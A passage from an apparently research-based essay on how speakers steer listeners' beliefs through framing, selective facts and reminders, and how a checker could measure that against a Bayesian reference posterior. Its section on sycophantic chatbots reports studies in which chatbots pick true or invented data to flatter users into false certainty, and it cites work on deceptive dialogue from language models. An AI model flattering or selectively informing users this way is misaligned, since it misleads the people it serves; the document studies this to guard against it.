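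If the framing effect came entirely from inference, limiting the speaker's choice should have weakened it reliably. The limit weakened it only occasionally, mainly in studies that tested the same people under different conditions. Competition weakened the effect consistently, which suggests that the speaker's reasons matter to listeners. Ghasemi and colleagues conclude that competition prompts people to think about these reasons more readily than a limit on the speaker's choice does. The effect that remained under the limit could therefore come from retrieval or from inferences that people didn't reconsider.

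*Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter experiment, which used irrelevant details instead of frames. Participants judged which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. They were told how likely each kind of clue was for each suspect, if that suspect was guilty. Some clues were equally likely whichever suspect was guilty, and a random process decided which clues appeared, so these details carried no evidence.

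| What participants received | How often they changed their estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant clue in the story | 76.3% | 14.2 points |
| An irrelevant ball in an equivalent problem about urns | 63.6% | 10.3 points |
| A message in the story saying there was no new information | 61.7% | 5.1 points |

The last row shows why the test needs a group that receives no new description. People often revise an estimate just because someone asks for it again. About 5 of the 14.2 points appeared without the irrelevant clue, so a checker who attributed all 14.2 to the clue would overstate its effect.

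After an irrelevant clue, people often returned to exactly 50%, even when earlier clues had strongly favoured one suspect. So telling people the probabilities does not guarantee that they will ignore irrelevant information. But this is weak evidence for sampling steering, because a detail that brought one suspect to mind should have moved estimates towards that suspect, and the irrelevant clues mentioned neither suspect.

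The evidence is thinner for the most famous framing effect. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme had a certain result, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In a slightly modified version by McKenzie and colleagues, 71% chose the certain option when its result was described as 200 people being saved, and 55% chose it when the result was described as 400 people dying.

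Since both options use the same kind of wording, an information explanation must show why a speaker who talks about lives saved would recommend the certain option. McKenzie and colleagues know of no work showing this, although they favour the information explanation for simpler frames. The standard wording also fails the first step of the random-frame test, because it leaves part of the certain option unstated. When Kühberger (1995) stated that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not, the effect disappeared.

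In their study of political labels such as "tax", Hardisty and colleagues changed the order of people's thoughts but did not tell them that the label had been chosen at random. Their results therefore can't show how much of the label's effect would remain if people knew the choice of word had no significance.

A checker also shouldn't assume that a frame has an effect. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) argues that many choices change little across a wide range of equivalent wordings. He also cites evidence that trading experience reduces the endowment effect, so results from one group of listeners may not apply to another.

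### Choices without a single right answer

McKenzie and colleagues offer a second defence of framing effects, which applies even when a frame carries no evidence. People don't always have complete preferences. Someone may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 without having an exact price in mind. If one description leads her to buy it for $15 and another leads her to decline it at that price, neither choice goes against her values, so neither is irrational.

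But the frame may still have steered her. A shopkeeper who knows which description sells the hat can take advantage of her uncertainty every time, without telling her anything new. If she were estimating a probability, a checker could measure the harm by testing whether the frame moved her further from the correct answer. But without an exact price for the hat, her choice may have no correct answer, so the checker can only compare it with the one she would have made without the frame.

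### A true frame with a false implication

Suppose 95% of patients survive for five years with the usual treatment. A clinic that sells the new treatment knows this, but tells a patient only that 85% survive with the new one. If she doesn't know the usual rate, she may infer from the wording that the new treatment is probably better. On the earlier figures, she will think there is a 67% chance that it is better, although it is worse.

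The patient has reasoned correctly from how doctors usually talk. A listener with perfect recall and the same knowledge would make the same mistake. The clinic's wording is misleading evidence, like a forged laboratory report, and a rule that banned only steering what people sample would permit it. Under the random-frame test, the effect would count as inference, so that result doesn't prove a message is harmless. A specification also needs a rule against giving people a false impression through words that are literally true.

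A checker can apply such a rule by repeating the Bayesian calculation with the speaker's actual habits. The patient assumes that the clinic chooses its words as doctors generally do. If the clinic says "survive" about every treatment, the wording is equally likely whether or not the treatment is better, so it should leave her at 50%. The 17 points above that come from her mistaken assumption about the clinic. The checker could learn the clinic's habits by giving it different sets of facts to describe and recording which frame it chooses.

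This comparison also identifies speakers who don't intend to mislead anyone. Suppose a company tries both descriptions of the treatment on thousands of customers and keeps the one that sells more. Its choice depends on sales, so customers can learn little from it about how the treatment compares with others. They may still interpret it as they would a doctor's choice. Koralus worries about AI systems that frame choices for very large numbers of people, and a system trained to produce whichever wording people accept most often would cause this problem.

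Listeners have some protection, because Ghasemi and colleagues found that people respond less to frames from a competitor. But a patient who thinks of the clinic as her adviser has no reason to be suspicious. Checking the facts won't protect her either, because the survival rate is correct. Albertazzi and colleagues make the same point about irrelevant details, which a speaker could use to delay an unwelcome conclusion without saying anything false.

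The clinic could avoid the false implication by saying that 85% of patients survive and 15% die with the new treatment, while 95% survive and 5% die with the usual one. The patient would then not have to guess from the clinic's wording which treatment has the better survival rate.

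## When the speaker chooses which facts to mention

The clinic that quoted an 85% survival rate told its patient something true that she didn't know. It misled her partly by leaving out the 95% survival rate for the usual treatment. Choosing which facts to tell someone is easy to confuse with reminding them of facts or naming possibilities, because all three can be done using only true statements.

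Suppose a woman is viewing a house for the second time. The estate agent tells her that the owners replaced the roof last year, which she didn't know. He reminds her that she liked the kitchen in March. He also mentions that the attic could become a study, which she could have worked out from the floor plan but hadn't considered.

Only the remark about the roof gives the woman evidence, unless she can learn something from the agent's choice to make the other two remarks, as with the nurse's mention of food poisoning. If the remarks about the kitchen or the attic raise her opinion of the house, a checker can treat the whole rise as steering. The remark about the roof should raise her opinion, but how much depends on how the agent came to mention it.

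A speaker can give the listener a fact, remind her of a bad winter and name a possible problem in one sentence: "The new roof means you won't get leaks like the ones in your old flat."

### What a selected fact is worth

Suppose the woman thinks there is a 50% chance that the house is well built. A surveyor has tested several parts of it. Each part has a 60% chance of passing if the house is well built and a 40% chance if it is badly built. The agent has read the survey and tells her about one part that passed.

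If he picked that part at random, Bayes' rule raises her probability to 60%. But suppose he read two results and would report a pass if he found one. He can then report a pass unless both parts failed, which gives him a probability of 1 − 0.4² = 84% in a well-built house and 1 − 0.6² = 64% in a badly built one. Her calculation should use these probabilities:

P(well built | he reports a pass) = (0.84 × 0.5) / (0.84 × 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.5) = 56.8%

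| How the agent chose the result | Chance he reports a pass, well built | Chance he reports a pass, badly built | Her correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| A pass if either of two parts passed | 84% | 64% | 56.8% |
| A pass if any of ten parts passed | 99.99% | 99.4% | 50.1% |

The same true sentence can be worth ten points, seven points or almost nothing, depending on how the agent chose it. An agent with ten results to choose from can nearly always find a pass, so the listener learns almost nothing from hearing about one.

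The mistake grows with repetition. If the agent reads a fresh pair of results five times and reports a pass each time, a listener who ignores the selection reaches a probability of 88%, while one who allows for it reaches 80%. Selection can also make a report stronger evidence. If the agent reports a failure only when both parts failed, the listener should lower her probability to 31%, rather than the 40% that a randomly chosen failure would justify.

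If the woman had good reason to think the agent picked results at random, she, like the clinic's patient, updated her beliefs correctly but from a false assumption about the speaker.

### Missing facts do not come to mind

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested whether people allow for selection when they know exactly how it works. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants estimated the average of the six. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding numbers from the other side only if needed to show at least three. Participants had to answer questions about this procedure correctly before beginning.

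In one task, the first number was 150. People who guessed high then saw 110, 150 and 110, but not the other two numbers, 50 and 90. They could infer that both missing numbers were below 100 and so would average 70. The best estimate was therefore (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70)/6, or 110. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. Participants' average answer was 119.4. A control group had the same information but saw a 70 in place of each missing number, and their average answer was 109.8.

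Across eight tasks, hiding some of the numbers moved people's estimates about halfway from the correct answer to the average of the visible numbers. But of the roughly half of participants who answered consistently enough for Enke to classify, 87% either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or did not correct at all. A checker who assumes that a listener makes half the correction would therefore get the average right but be wrong about most of these participants.

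Enke then tested whether people found the correction too hard or never thought of the missing numbers. When the computer hid numbers at random, leaving no selection to correct for, many people still averaged only what they could see. Harder arithmetic increased the neglect even in tasks where every missing number had to be a 70. And a one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown reduced the median neglect from 0.5 to 0.1, on a scale where 0 means full correction and 1 means none. (The mean fell only to 0.3, so some people probably did find the correction difficult.)

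Selecting facts can therefore supply evidence and also steer which hypotheses and memories people sample. In the task above, both groups had the same evidence, so the gap of almost ten points between them came from what they thought of.

*On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) found a similar neglect in legal disputes. Students read the background to six cases, and some also read the arguments for one side. They then predicted how many of 20 jurors who had read both sides would favour the plaintiff. The students were told repeatedly that the jurors had seen more than they had.

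Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, and those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. Those who read both sides predicted 11.3. When actors delivered longer arguments on video, the gap between the one-sided groups grew to nearly five votes. In both experiments, people who knew only one side gave slightly narrower ranges for their predictions than people who knew both. They were more confident, although their predictions were no more accurate on average and sometimes less accurate. A one-sided case is consistent, and people seem to take consistency as a sign that they can predict well.

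This experiment is less clearly about selected evidence than Enke's, because the arguments added no facts to the background that every student had read. Students could learn something from the arguments about what the jurors had read, but otherwise the arguments mainly drew attention to one side's reasons. Brenner and colleagues found that attention to the other side removed much of the bias. In their last experiment, the gap between the one-sided groups fell from 7.1 votes to 2.7 when students first rated how strong they expected the missing arguments to be. These students expected the missing arguments to be only slightly weaker than the ones they had read, so the bias among students who gave no rating probably came less from underrating the other side than from failing to consider it.

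A speaker can also say nothing. Suppose equal numbers of restaurants have each hygiene score from 1 to 5, and each restaurant can publish its score or keep quiet. If diners assume that a silent restaurant is average, restaurants with a 4 or a 5 will publish. Silent restaurants then average 2, so those with a 3 should publish too. The same reasoning then applies to those with a 2, leaving only the 1s silent. Fully sceptical diners would therefore assume that a silent restaurant has a 1.

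*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment with a simple game of this type, in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, unless they received repeated feedback. On average, senders predicted how receivers would act, so they could profit from this lack of scepticism. Feedback may need to be extensive to help, because Enke's participants did no better after six practice tasks with feedback.

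A selective sample of facts can mislead people even when no one is trying to persuade them. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) had people learn about investments from other people's outcomes and found strong evidence that they failed to account for how those outcomes were selected. The bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. So a checker who finds that a listener has a mistaken belief can't conclude from this alone that a speaker selected facts to mislead her.

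### A judge who makes no mistakes

A rule could address neglect by requiring that listeners end up with the beliefs that Bayes' rule justifies, but an example in Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* shows why that isn't enough. Kamenica (2019) defines this kind of persuasion as influencing behaviour by giving information to people who understand how it was generated and respond as Bayesians.

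A prosecutor wants a conviction, and the judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both initially think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to conduct and must report the result honestly. The judge knows which investigation he chose.

Without an investigation, the judge always acquits, because innocence is more likely. If an investigation reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that, out of 1,000 defendants, incriminates all 300 who are guilty and 300 of the 700 who are innocent. An incriminating result then means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 600 defendants, although she knows that only 300 are guilty.

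The judge remembers everything and reads the evidence correctly. She puts the probability of guilt at 50% after an incriminating result and at zero after any other. Weighted by how often each result occurs, these average 30%, as they should. But her decision changes only when the probability reaches 50%, and the prosecutor designed the investigation to get her to exactly 50% as often as possible.

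The investigation also doesn't help the judge decide more cases correctly. She gets 700 of the 1,000 right (convicting 300 guilty people and acquitting 400 innocent ones), the same number as if she had acquitted everybody without hearing any evidence. An investigation that revealed the truth would have let her get all 1,000 right. So a rule that requires only correct updating would allow a speaker to present evidence that raises convictions from none to 600 without making the judge any more accurate.

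### A chatbot that agrees with the user

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows that choosing which facts to mention can do serious damage even when the speaker, unlike the prosecutor, has no goal or plan. A sycophantic chatbot is one that tends to agree with its users' opinions and validate them. Journalists and campaigners have reported people becoming dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots, and Chandra and colleagues investigated whether sycophancy alone could cause this.

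Their model has a user who is unsure about one yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation proceeds as follows:

1. The user voices an opinion, which she draws at random from her current beliefs. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that vaccines are safe, she argues for safety 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of data about the question. Each points to "safe" with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are not.
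3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it picks the report that will most increase her belief in the opinion she just voiced, and otherwise it picks one at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

In the simulations, vaccines were safe and the user started out 50% confident that they were. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of the false answer at some point. The table compares these rates with the rate for an impartial chatbot, where π is 0.

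| | User who assumes the chatbot is impartial | User who knows it may flatter her |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that may invent data | Higher for every π from 0.1, reaching half of all conversations at π = 1 | Higher for π from 0.1 to 0.5, then declining |
| Chatbot limited to true data | Lower than with invented data, but still above the impartial rate even at π = 0.1 | Higher for every π from 0.2 |

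The rate is one half because a chatbot that always flatters and may invent data gives the user no information about vaccines, so she becomes certain of whichever opinion she happened to voice first.

True data can mislead her even though 60% of it favours the truth. If she argues that vaccines are dangerous, a flattering chatbot limited to true data can support her unless both pieces of data point to "safe", so it supports her 64% of the time. If she argues that they are safe, it can support her 84% of the time. When she is 50% confident in the truth, the two cases average out, and 60% of the reports favour the truth, just as with an impartial chatbot. But if several reports happen to go against the truth, she argues for the false answer more often. Once she has heard three more reports against the truth than for it, her belief in the truth is down to 23%, and the next report is more likely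 to mislead her than to correct her.

A user who trusts the chatbot becomes 99% confident of the false answer once she has heard twelve more reports against the truth than in favor of it. In a conversation with no time limit, the chance that this ever happens is about 15% if the chatbot always chooses which true data to report so as to flatter her, compared with 0.8% if it is impartial.

This user is an ideal Bayesian only in a limited sense, because she updates perfectly on a false assumption about the chatbot. A stronger test is a user who knows that the chatbot may flatter her, understands how, and estimates π during the conversation. She reaches false certainty much less often. When the chatbot invents data, she also notices very heavy flattery, so her rate of false certainty falls at high values of π. A chatbot limited to true data misleads her *more* often than one that may invent them.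 Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is because selection among true facts is harder for her to detect.

But the effect on this informed user can't be large. If every value of π is equally likely, as she assumes, and vaccines are safe, her odds in favour of the false answer average 1 to 1 over all the conversations she might have, so they can reach 99 to 1 in at most one conversation in 99. Chandra and colleagues accept that the remaining increase is small in some cases, but point out that even a small rate can affect many people when a chatbot has a billion users.

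The informed user in the simulations is also an optimistic model of a real person. Chandra and colleagues describe two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who kept spiralling even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them. They also cite studies in which some people noticed the flattery and welcomed it. The simulations used arbitrary numbers and a single yes-or-no question, so they can't predict how often real conversations go wrong. But they show that combining a warning label with a ban on false statements doesn't fully solve the problem.

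### Examples that fit the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026) model an even simpler selection rule in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. In their model, a user tells the chatbot her current hypothesis, h\*, and the chatbot replies with an example drawn from P(d | h\*), the distribution of data she would expect to see if h\* were true. She mistakes it for an example from the real world and updates her beliefs.

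Such examples leave her beliefs unchanged on average. Suppose she gives the first of two hypotheses a 60% chance. An example of type A appears 60% of the time under that hypothesis and 40% of the time under the other. She voices the first hypothesis 60% of the time, so the chatbot gives her type A with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Type A raises her belief in the first hypothesis to 69.2%, and type B lowers it to 50%. The average is 0.52 × 69.2% + 0.48 × 50% = 60%, the same as her starting belief. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds for any set of hypotheses and any number of rounds.

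A user whose chatbot keeps giving her examples that fit one hypothesis becomes more and more certain of it, whether or not it is true. If a large group of such users started out 60% confident in the first of two hypotheses, 60% of them would eventually be certain of it and 40% would be certain of the second. The group's average belief would still be 60%, so a checker who measured only that average would conclude that the chatbot had no effect.

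Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to find the rule behind them, which was that all three are even. Many people first guess a narrower rule, such as "increases by 2". Over three rounds, each participant guessed the rule, rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right, and received another sequence from a chatbot running GPT-5.1.

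| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Even numbers that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Even numbers that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In another group, the chatbot had instructions to validate people enthusiastically but none about sequences, and 11.8% found the rule.

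Even among people who failed to find the rule, those shown sequences that fit their guesses became more confident, while those whose guesses the chatbot contradicted became less confident. An ordinary chatbot with no instruction to flatter raised confidence about as much as one told to confirm every guess.

The evidence on discovery is weaker. The difference between fitting and contradicting sequences, 8.4% against 14.1%, was not statistically significant. The large gap between random numbers and the uninstructed chatbot was significant, but Batista and Griffiths had not planned that comparison, and more people in the random group dropped out before giving a final rating. The puzzle also has low stakes, so the results may not apply well to political or medical beliefs.

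Random sequences did better than sequences chosen to contradict people. The sequence 2, 8, 14 refutes "increases by 2" but still fits "even numbers in increasing order". Five times in six, three different numbers in random order won't be increasing, so they refute both guesses. A chatbot that challenges only what the user has just said can leave her next mistaken guess unchallenged.

### Why a rule on steering needs a companion

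A rule could compare a listener's belief after a message with the belief that correct updating on that message would produce. This would flag the error of the participants in Enke's experiment who ignored the missing numbers. It would also flag the agent's exaggerated effect on the house buyer, if the calculation used the way the agent actually selects facts rather than the way the buyer assumed he does. It would not flag the prosecutor, because the judge's belief is correct given the investigation the prosecutor chose. It also would not flag the flattering chatbot when it misleads an informed user.

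A rule against steering therefore needs a second rule about how speakers select facts, such as requiring them to select facts in the same way whichever side the facts favour. The second rule can't ban selection, since a doctor who read out every known fact about a drug would help nobody. It also can't depend on the speaker's intent, because Chandra and colleagues' chatbot has no aim of convincing the user of anything beyond the opinion she just voiced, yet false certainty still develops over many rounds.

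Checking the companion rule also requires knowing which facts the speaker could have mentioned, because an agent could say "one part of the house passed its test" after reading one result or ten.

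## Setting the yardstick: the full Bayesian posterior

The doctor's question about malaria moved her patient closer to the answer that full consideration would give, while the insurance agent's question moved his customer further from it. A rule based on this comparison requires a checker to calculate the fully considered answer and measure how far each listener's answer is from it.

The obvious candidate for that answer is the reference posterior, the probabilities that exact Bayesian updating over every hypothesis would give. By this standard, a message helps a listener if it leaves her closer to the reference posterior than silence would have, and harms her if it leaves her further away.

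Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, use a similar yardstick for deception, but they measure distance from the truth. For each fact about a house, for example, they take the gap between the buyer's belief and the truth after the conversation and subtract the gap before it. They compared this measure with one that records only how far beliefs move, in either direction. Across 60 conversations that 20 people rated for deceptiveness, the truth-based measure correlated with the ratings at 0.79 and the other at 0.74.

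Measuring how far a belief is from the truth works when the speaker knows the answer, as a seller knows whether the house has a garage, but it works badly for uncertain questions. Suppose a doctor's patients each have a 15% probability of malaria. Patients who put the probability at 0% are 15 points from the truth on average, while those who correctly put it at 15% are 25.5 points away (0.15 × 85 + 0.85 × 15). By this measure, the doctor should leave her patients thinking that malaria is impossible. Measuring distance from the reference posterior avoids this problem.

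### Measuring the distance

For a single probability, the simplest distance is the absolute difference. If r is the reference posterior, m the listener's judgment after the message and s the silence baseline, the effect of the message is:

|m − r| − |s − r|

A negative result means the message helped. A message that raises a judgment helps if r is above the midpoint between s and m, and harms if r is below it. The doctor raised her patient's estimate from 0% to 20%, so her question helped if the correct probability was above 10%. A checker can therefore often tell whether a message helped without knowing r exactly.

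If the message contains evidence, r has to include that evidence in both terms. Suppose a listener correctly puts a risk at 50%, then hears a test result that justifies 90% and moves only to 80%. Measured against 90%, her error fell from 40 points to 10. A checker who measured her old belief against 50% and her new one against 90% would find that her error rose from 0 to 10, and would blame the speaker for an informative message.

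For a whole distribution, the usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. With P for the reference posterior and Q for the listener's probabilities, it is:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(h) log₂(P(h) / Q(h))

The divergence is measured in bits and is zero only when the two distributions match. Because it depends on ratios, it and the absolute difference can give conflicting results even for a single yes-or-no question. The last row below is a new example, in which a message makes a man overestimate a risk he had almost dismissed.

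| Listener | Reference | Belief without and with the message | Absolute difference | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's patient (malaria) | 15% | 0%, then 20% | 15 points, then 5 | Infinite, then 0.01 bits |
| Insurer's customer (stomach cancer) | 0.1% | 0%, then 20% | 0.1 points, then 19.9 | Infinite, then 0.31 bits |
| Man with a small real risk | 1% | 0.01%, then 3% | 0.99 points, then 2 | 0.05 bits, then 0.01 |

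In the last row, the man understated his risk a hundredfold and then overstated it threefold. Measured by the divergence, this change is an improvement, which seems right if the risk is serious. But the insurer's question also counts as an improvement, because the divergence is infinite for anyone who assigns 0% to something possible. If the checker assumes instead that the customer started at 0.01%, the divergence rises from 0.002 to 0.31 bits, and the question counts as harmful. A checker who uses the divergence must set a minimum probability for hypotheses that have not come to mind, and the verdict can depend on that minimum.

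The two measures can also disagree because one covers a single question and the other covers all the hypotheses. In the diagnosis example, the reference posterior is 85% for food poisoning, 12% for a cold and 3% for stomach cancer. Suppose a message moves a patient from 76%, 20% and 4% to 60%, 12% and 28%. Her probability of a gastrointestinal disease (food poisoning or stomach cancer) rises from 80% to 88%, which almost exactly matches the reference. Yet the divergence rises from 0.04 to 0.33 bits, because she now greatly overestimates stomach cancer.

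Either measure can miss steering when it is averaged over many listeners. In Leung's model, using the same figures as before, the voter with a single memory about immigration would be at 70% or 30% with perfect recall. When he recalls nothing he stays at 50%, which is 20 points off. Without the persuader this happens 40% of the time, so his average error is 8 points. With a persuader he doesn't suspect, the frequency and average size of his errors stay the same, but seven out of eight are in the persuader's favour, instead of half. A checker should therefore record the direction of errors as well as their size.

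### Prompts that improve judgment

By this yardstick, steering isn't always harmful, because naming a hypothesis can repair an omission.

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested a general version of this idea, which they trace to Francis Bacon. They proposed that many biases in social judgment arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. In two experiments, people assessed new evidence on a social issue or tested their impressions of someone's personality. Getting them to consider the opposite reduced their bias more than asking them to be fair and unbiased.

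Later work extended the technique. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts who listed arguments against an anchor moved less towards it. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, Hirt and Markman showed that considering any alternative outcome had similar benefits to considering the opposite one. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, however, the technique lowered only some of the inflated ratings that people gave a supplier after a high anchor.

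The technique may also work by moving people towards the middle, which should worry a checker because it would happen even when their first answer was right. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two possible explanations. People may split the difference between their first answer and the alternative, or the alternative may make them feel uncertain and choose a middle answer. Suppose a patient is 95% sure that she has food poisoning, considers an alternative and drops to 70%. Her new estimate is closer to the correct probability only if that probability is below 82.5%.

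Medical checklists are closer to the doctor's question because they name particular illnesses. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, gave 90 medical students six simulated patients who were short of breath. Some students worked without help, some had to write down every diagnosis they considered, and some also received a list of 17 possible diagnoses. The list included the right diagnosis for only half the cases, and the students knew it might be incomplete.

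| Help received | Correct final diagnosis | Average confidence (10 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 59 |
| Instruction to write down alternatives | 53% | 65 |
| The instruction and a list with the right diagnosis | 75% | 73 |
| The instruction and a list without it | 43% | 68 |

The general instruction had no significant effect on accuracy, and neither did the incomplete list, although students who used that list did six points worse than those without help. If that loss is real, such a list still improves accuracy overall as long as it includes the right diagnosis at least one time in five (6/32). The bigger concern is that students with the incomplete list were more confident than students without help but no more accurate. Someone with a bad list may therefore be further from the reference posterior than a count of correct answers suggests.

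The timing of suggestions also matters. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) had 297 family doctors diagnose nine simulated patients. Doctors who saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions were right 69% of the time, compared with 63% for doctors without a list. Those who saw a list only after giving a first diagnosis were right 65% of the time, which was not a reliable improvement over having no list. The early list always contained the right answer, so a list used in real practice would probably help less.

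It isn't clear that such lists work by making doctors doubt their first idea. Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues tested for this effect in three experiments (*Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, 2022) and found no clear and consistent influence on doctors' reasoning. In the first, doctors' certainty in their initial diagnosis fell by 1.0 point on a ten-point scale when they had seen a list and by 0.7 when they hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a doctor who sees her own hypothesis on the list may become more confident in it.

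Other studies of checklists have had mixed results. *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* cites work in which checklists reduced errors in reading electrocardiograms and examining hearts. But *Diagnostic Errors* found no significant difference among trainee surgeons (p = 0.56), and *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, includes another study in which a checklist did no better than usual care.

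Lists written by AI models have similarly mixed effects. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI help and 65% without it. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, found that a model's ten suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. When the list lacked the right disease, doctors often did no better than before and sometimes did worse.

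Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested how advice from GPT-4, by then an old model, affected the diagnoses of 101 radiologists. A ranked list of five diagnoses improved accuracy by 2.5 percentage points over no advice, which was not significant. When the top diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists chose it in 63% to 80% of cases. Radiologists who received a single wrong diagnosis followed it in 25% to 31% of cases, though the two formats weren't always wrong on the same cases. Listing alternatives evidently doesn't ensure that people consider them, and both the order and the contents of a list can steer people.

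### Whose beliefs, and which facts

The invented table of diseases gave everyone the same priors and likelihoods. Real listeners start from different ones, so a checker has to decide whether to use the listener's own or the best available.

Suppose the patient wrongly believes that malaria has almost disappeared from the country she visited. Her premises imply a 1% probability that she has malaria, while the best medical data imply 15%. The doctor's question raises her estimate from 0% to 20%. This is closer to 15% but further from 1%, so the question helps her if the yardstick is the medical data and harms her if it is her own premises. If the doctor also tells her how many travellers have returned from there with malaria, the two yardsticks agree, because she now has the evidence she lacked. Using the listener's premises therefore gives speakers a reason to explain their evidence as well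 as name possibilities.

But a listener's premises may be badly wrong. If a man believes that a herbal tea cures most infections, a shopkeeper who reminds him of the tea may bring him closer to the conclusion his own beliefs support. The reminder helps him by his own premises, but it may harm his health.

Calculating the posterior from the listener's own premises keeps her picture of the world fixed, which isolates errors that come from what she failed to think of. Using the best available premises gives a better estimate of the harm, because it also accounts for her mistakes about the world. A checker can calculate both. If the two results differ, the listener probably needs facts more than a change in what comes to mind.

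The listener's premises are hard to measure because her answers to questions about them also depend on what she happens to think of. People are better at judging relative probabilities, so a checker can partly solve this by asking whether malaria is more likely than flu, and by how much, and building the distribution from such comparisons. Showing her the full list of hypotheses and taking her answer as the reference is less safe. Dasgupta and colleagues note that even then, people come close to Bayes' rule mainly on familiar kinds of task, such as predicting how long everyday events will last, and can go badly wrong when they reason consciously about rare events.

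The checker must also decide which of the listener's stored facts count as known. A homeowner may have read a report about local flooding ten years ago. If everything she has ever read counts, reminding her of the report supplies no evidence, even if she has completely forgotten it. If only what she can recall unaided counts, nearly every reminder supplies evidence, and the checker can't use the rule to detect steering through memory.

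A reasonable compromise is to count a fact as known if the listener would recognise it as something she already believed. If she says "yes, I'd forgotten that", the speaker reminded her of a known fact, but if she says "I had no idea", the speaker informed her, even if she once read the report. People sometimes claim to have known things they have only just heard, so a checker should test recognition before the conversation, with some false statements among the true ones.

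### Hypotheses the listener had never conceived

The patient had heard of malaria. If the doctor had named a disease the patient had never heard of, the calculation would have had no starting point, because Bayes' rule adjusts a prior probability and a person has no prior for something she has never conceived of. Giving it a prior of zero doesn't help, because zero times any likelihood is still zero.

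Such gaps affect experts too. Dasgupta and colleagues recount that Johannes Kepler long assumed that planets move in circles. He considered several alternatives before he reached the ellipse, and they attribute his difficulty to a failure to generate the right hypothesis.

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes a rule that when someone becomes aware of a new possibility, the relative probabilities of the old ones stay the same. Suppose a patient gives food poisoning a probability of 60% and flu 40%, then learns of an unfamiliar disease and gives it 20%. Food poisoning falls to 48% and flu to 32%, so food poisoning is still one and a half times as likely as flu. The rule is called "reverse" because in ordinary Bayesian updating, when evidence rules out a possibility, the probabilities of the others rise in the same proportion.

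The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new disease should get, so a checker has to get the 20% figure from another source. When the listener knows nothing about the disease, the only sensible source is the best available data, even for a checker who would otherwise prefer the listener's own premises.

The result can also depend on how the listener had divided up the possibilities. Suppose the unfamiliar disease is viral, and she had given flu 50% and bacterial food poisoning 50%. If she gives the new disease 20% and keeps the other two equal, they get 40% each, and the total probability of a virus rises to 60%. But if she had divided the possibilities into "a virus" and "bacteria", keeping those two equal leaves the probability of a virus at 50%. The rule doesn't determine which division to preserve.

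Sometimes the relative probabilities should change. In later work, Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out possibilities that a person had taken seriously. Someone who learns of the new disease may also get evidence about the old ones, for example that doctors often mistake the new disease for flu. The checker should then add the new possibility before applying Bayes' rule to the evidence.

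A listener may also expect to have missed something. Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who anticipate discovering things they can't yet imagine. If a patient has reserved 10% for "an illness I've never heard of", a new disease can take its probability from that reserve without changing the patient's other probabilities. This case is easier for a checker because the new disease has a prior of at most 10%.

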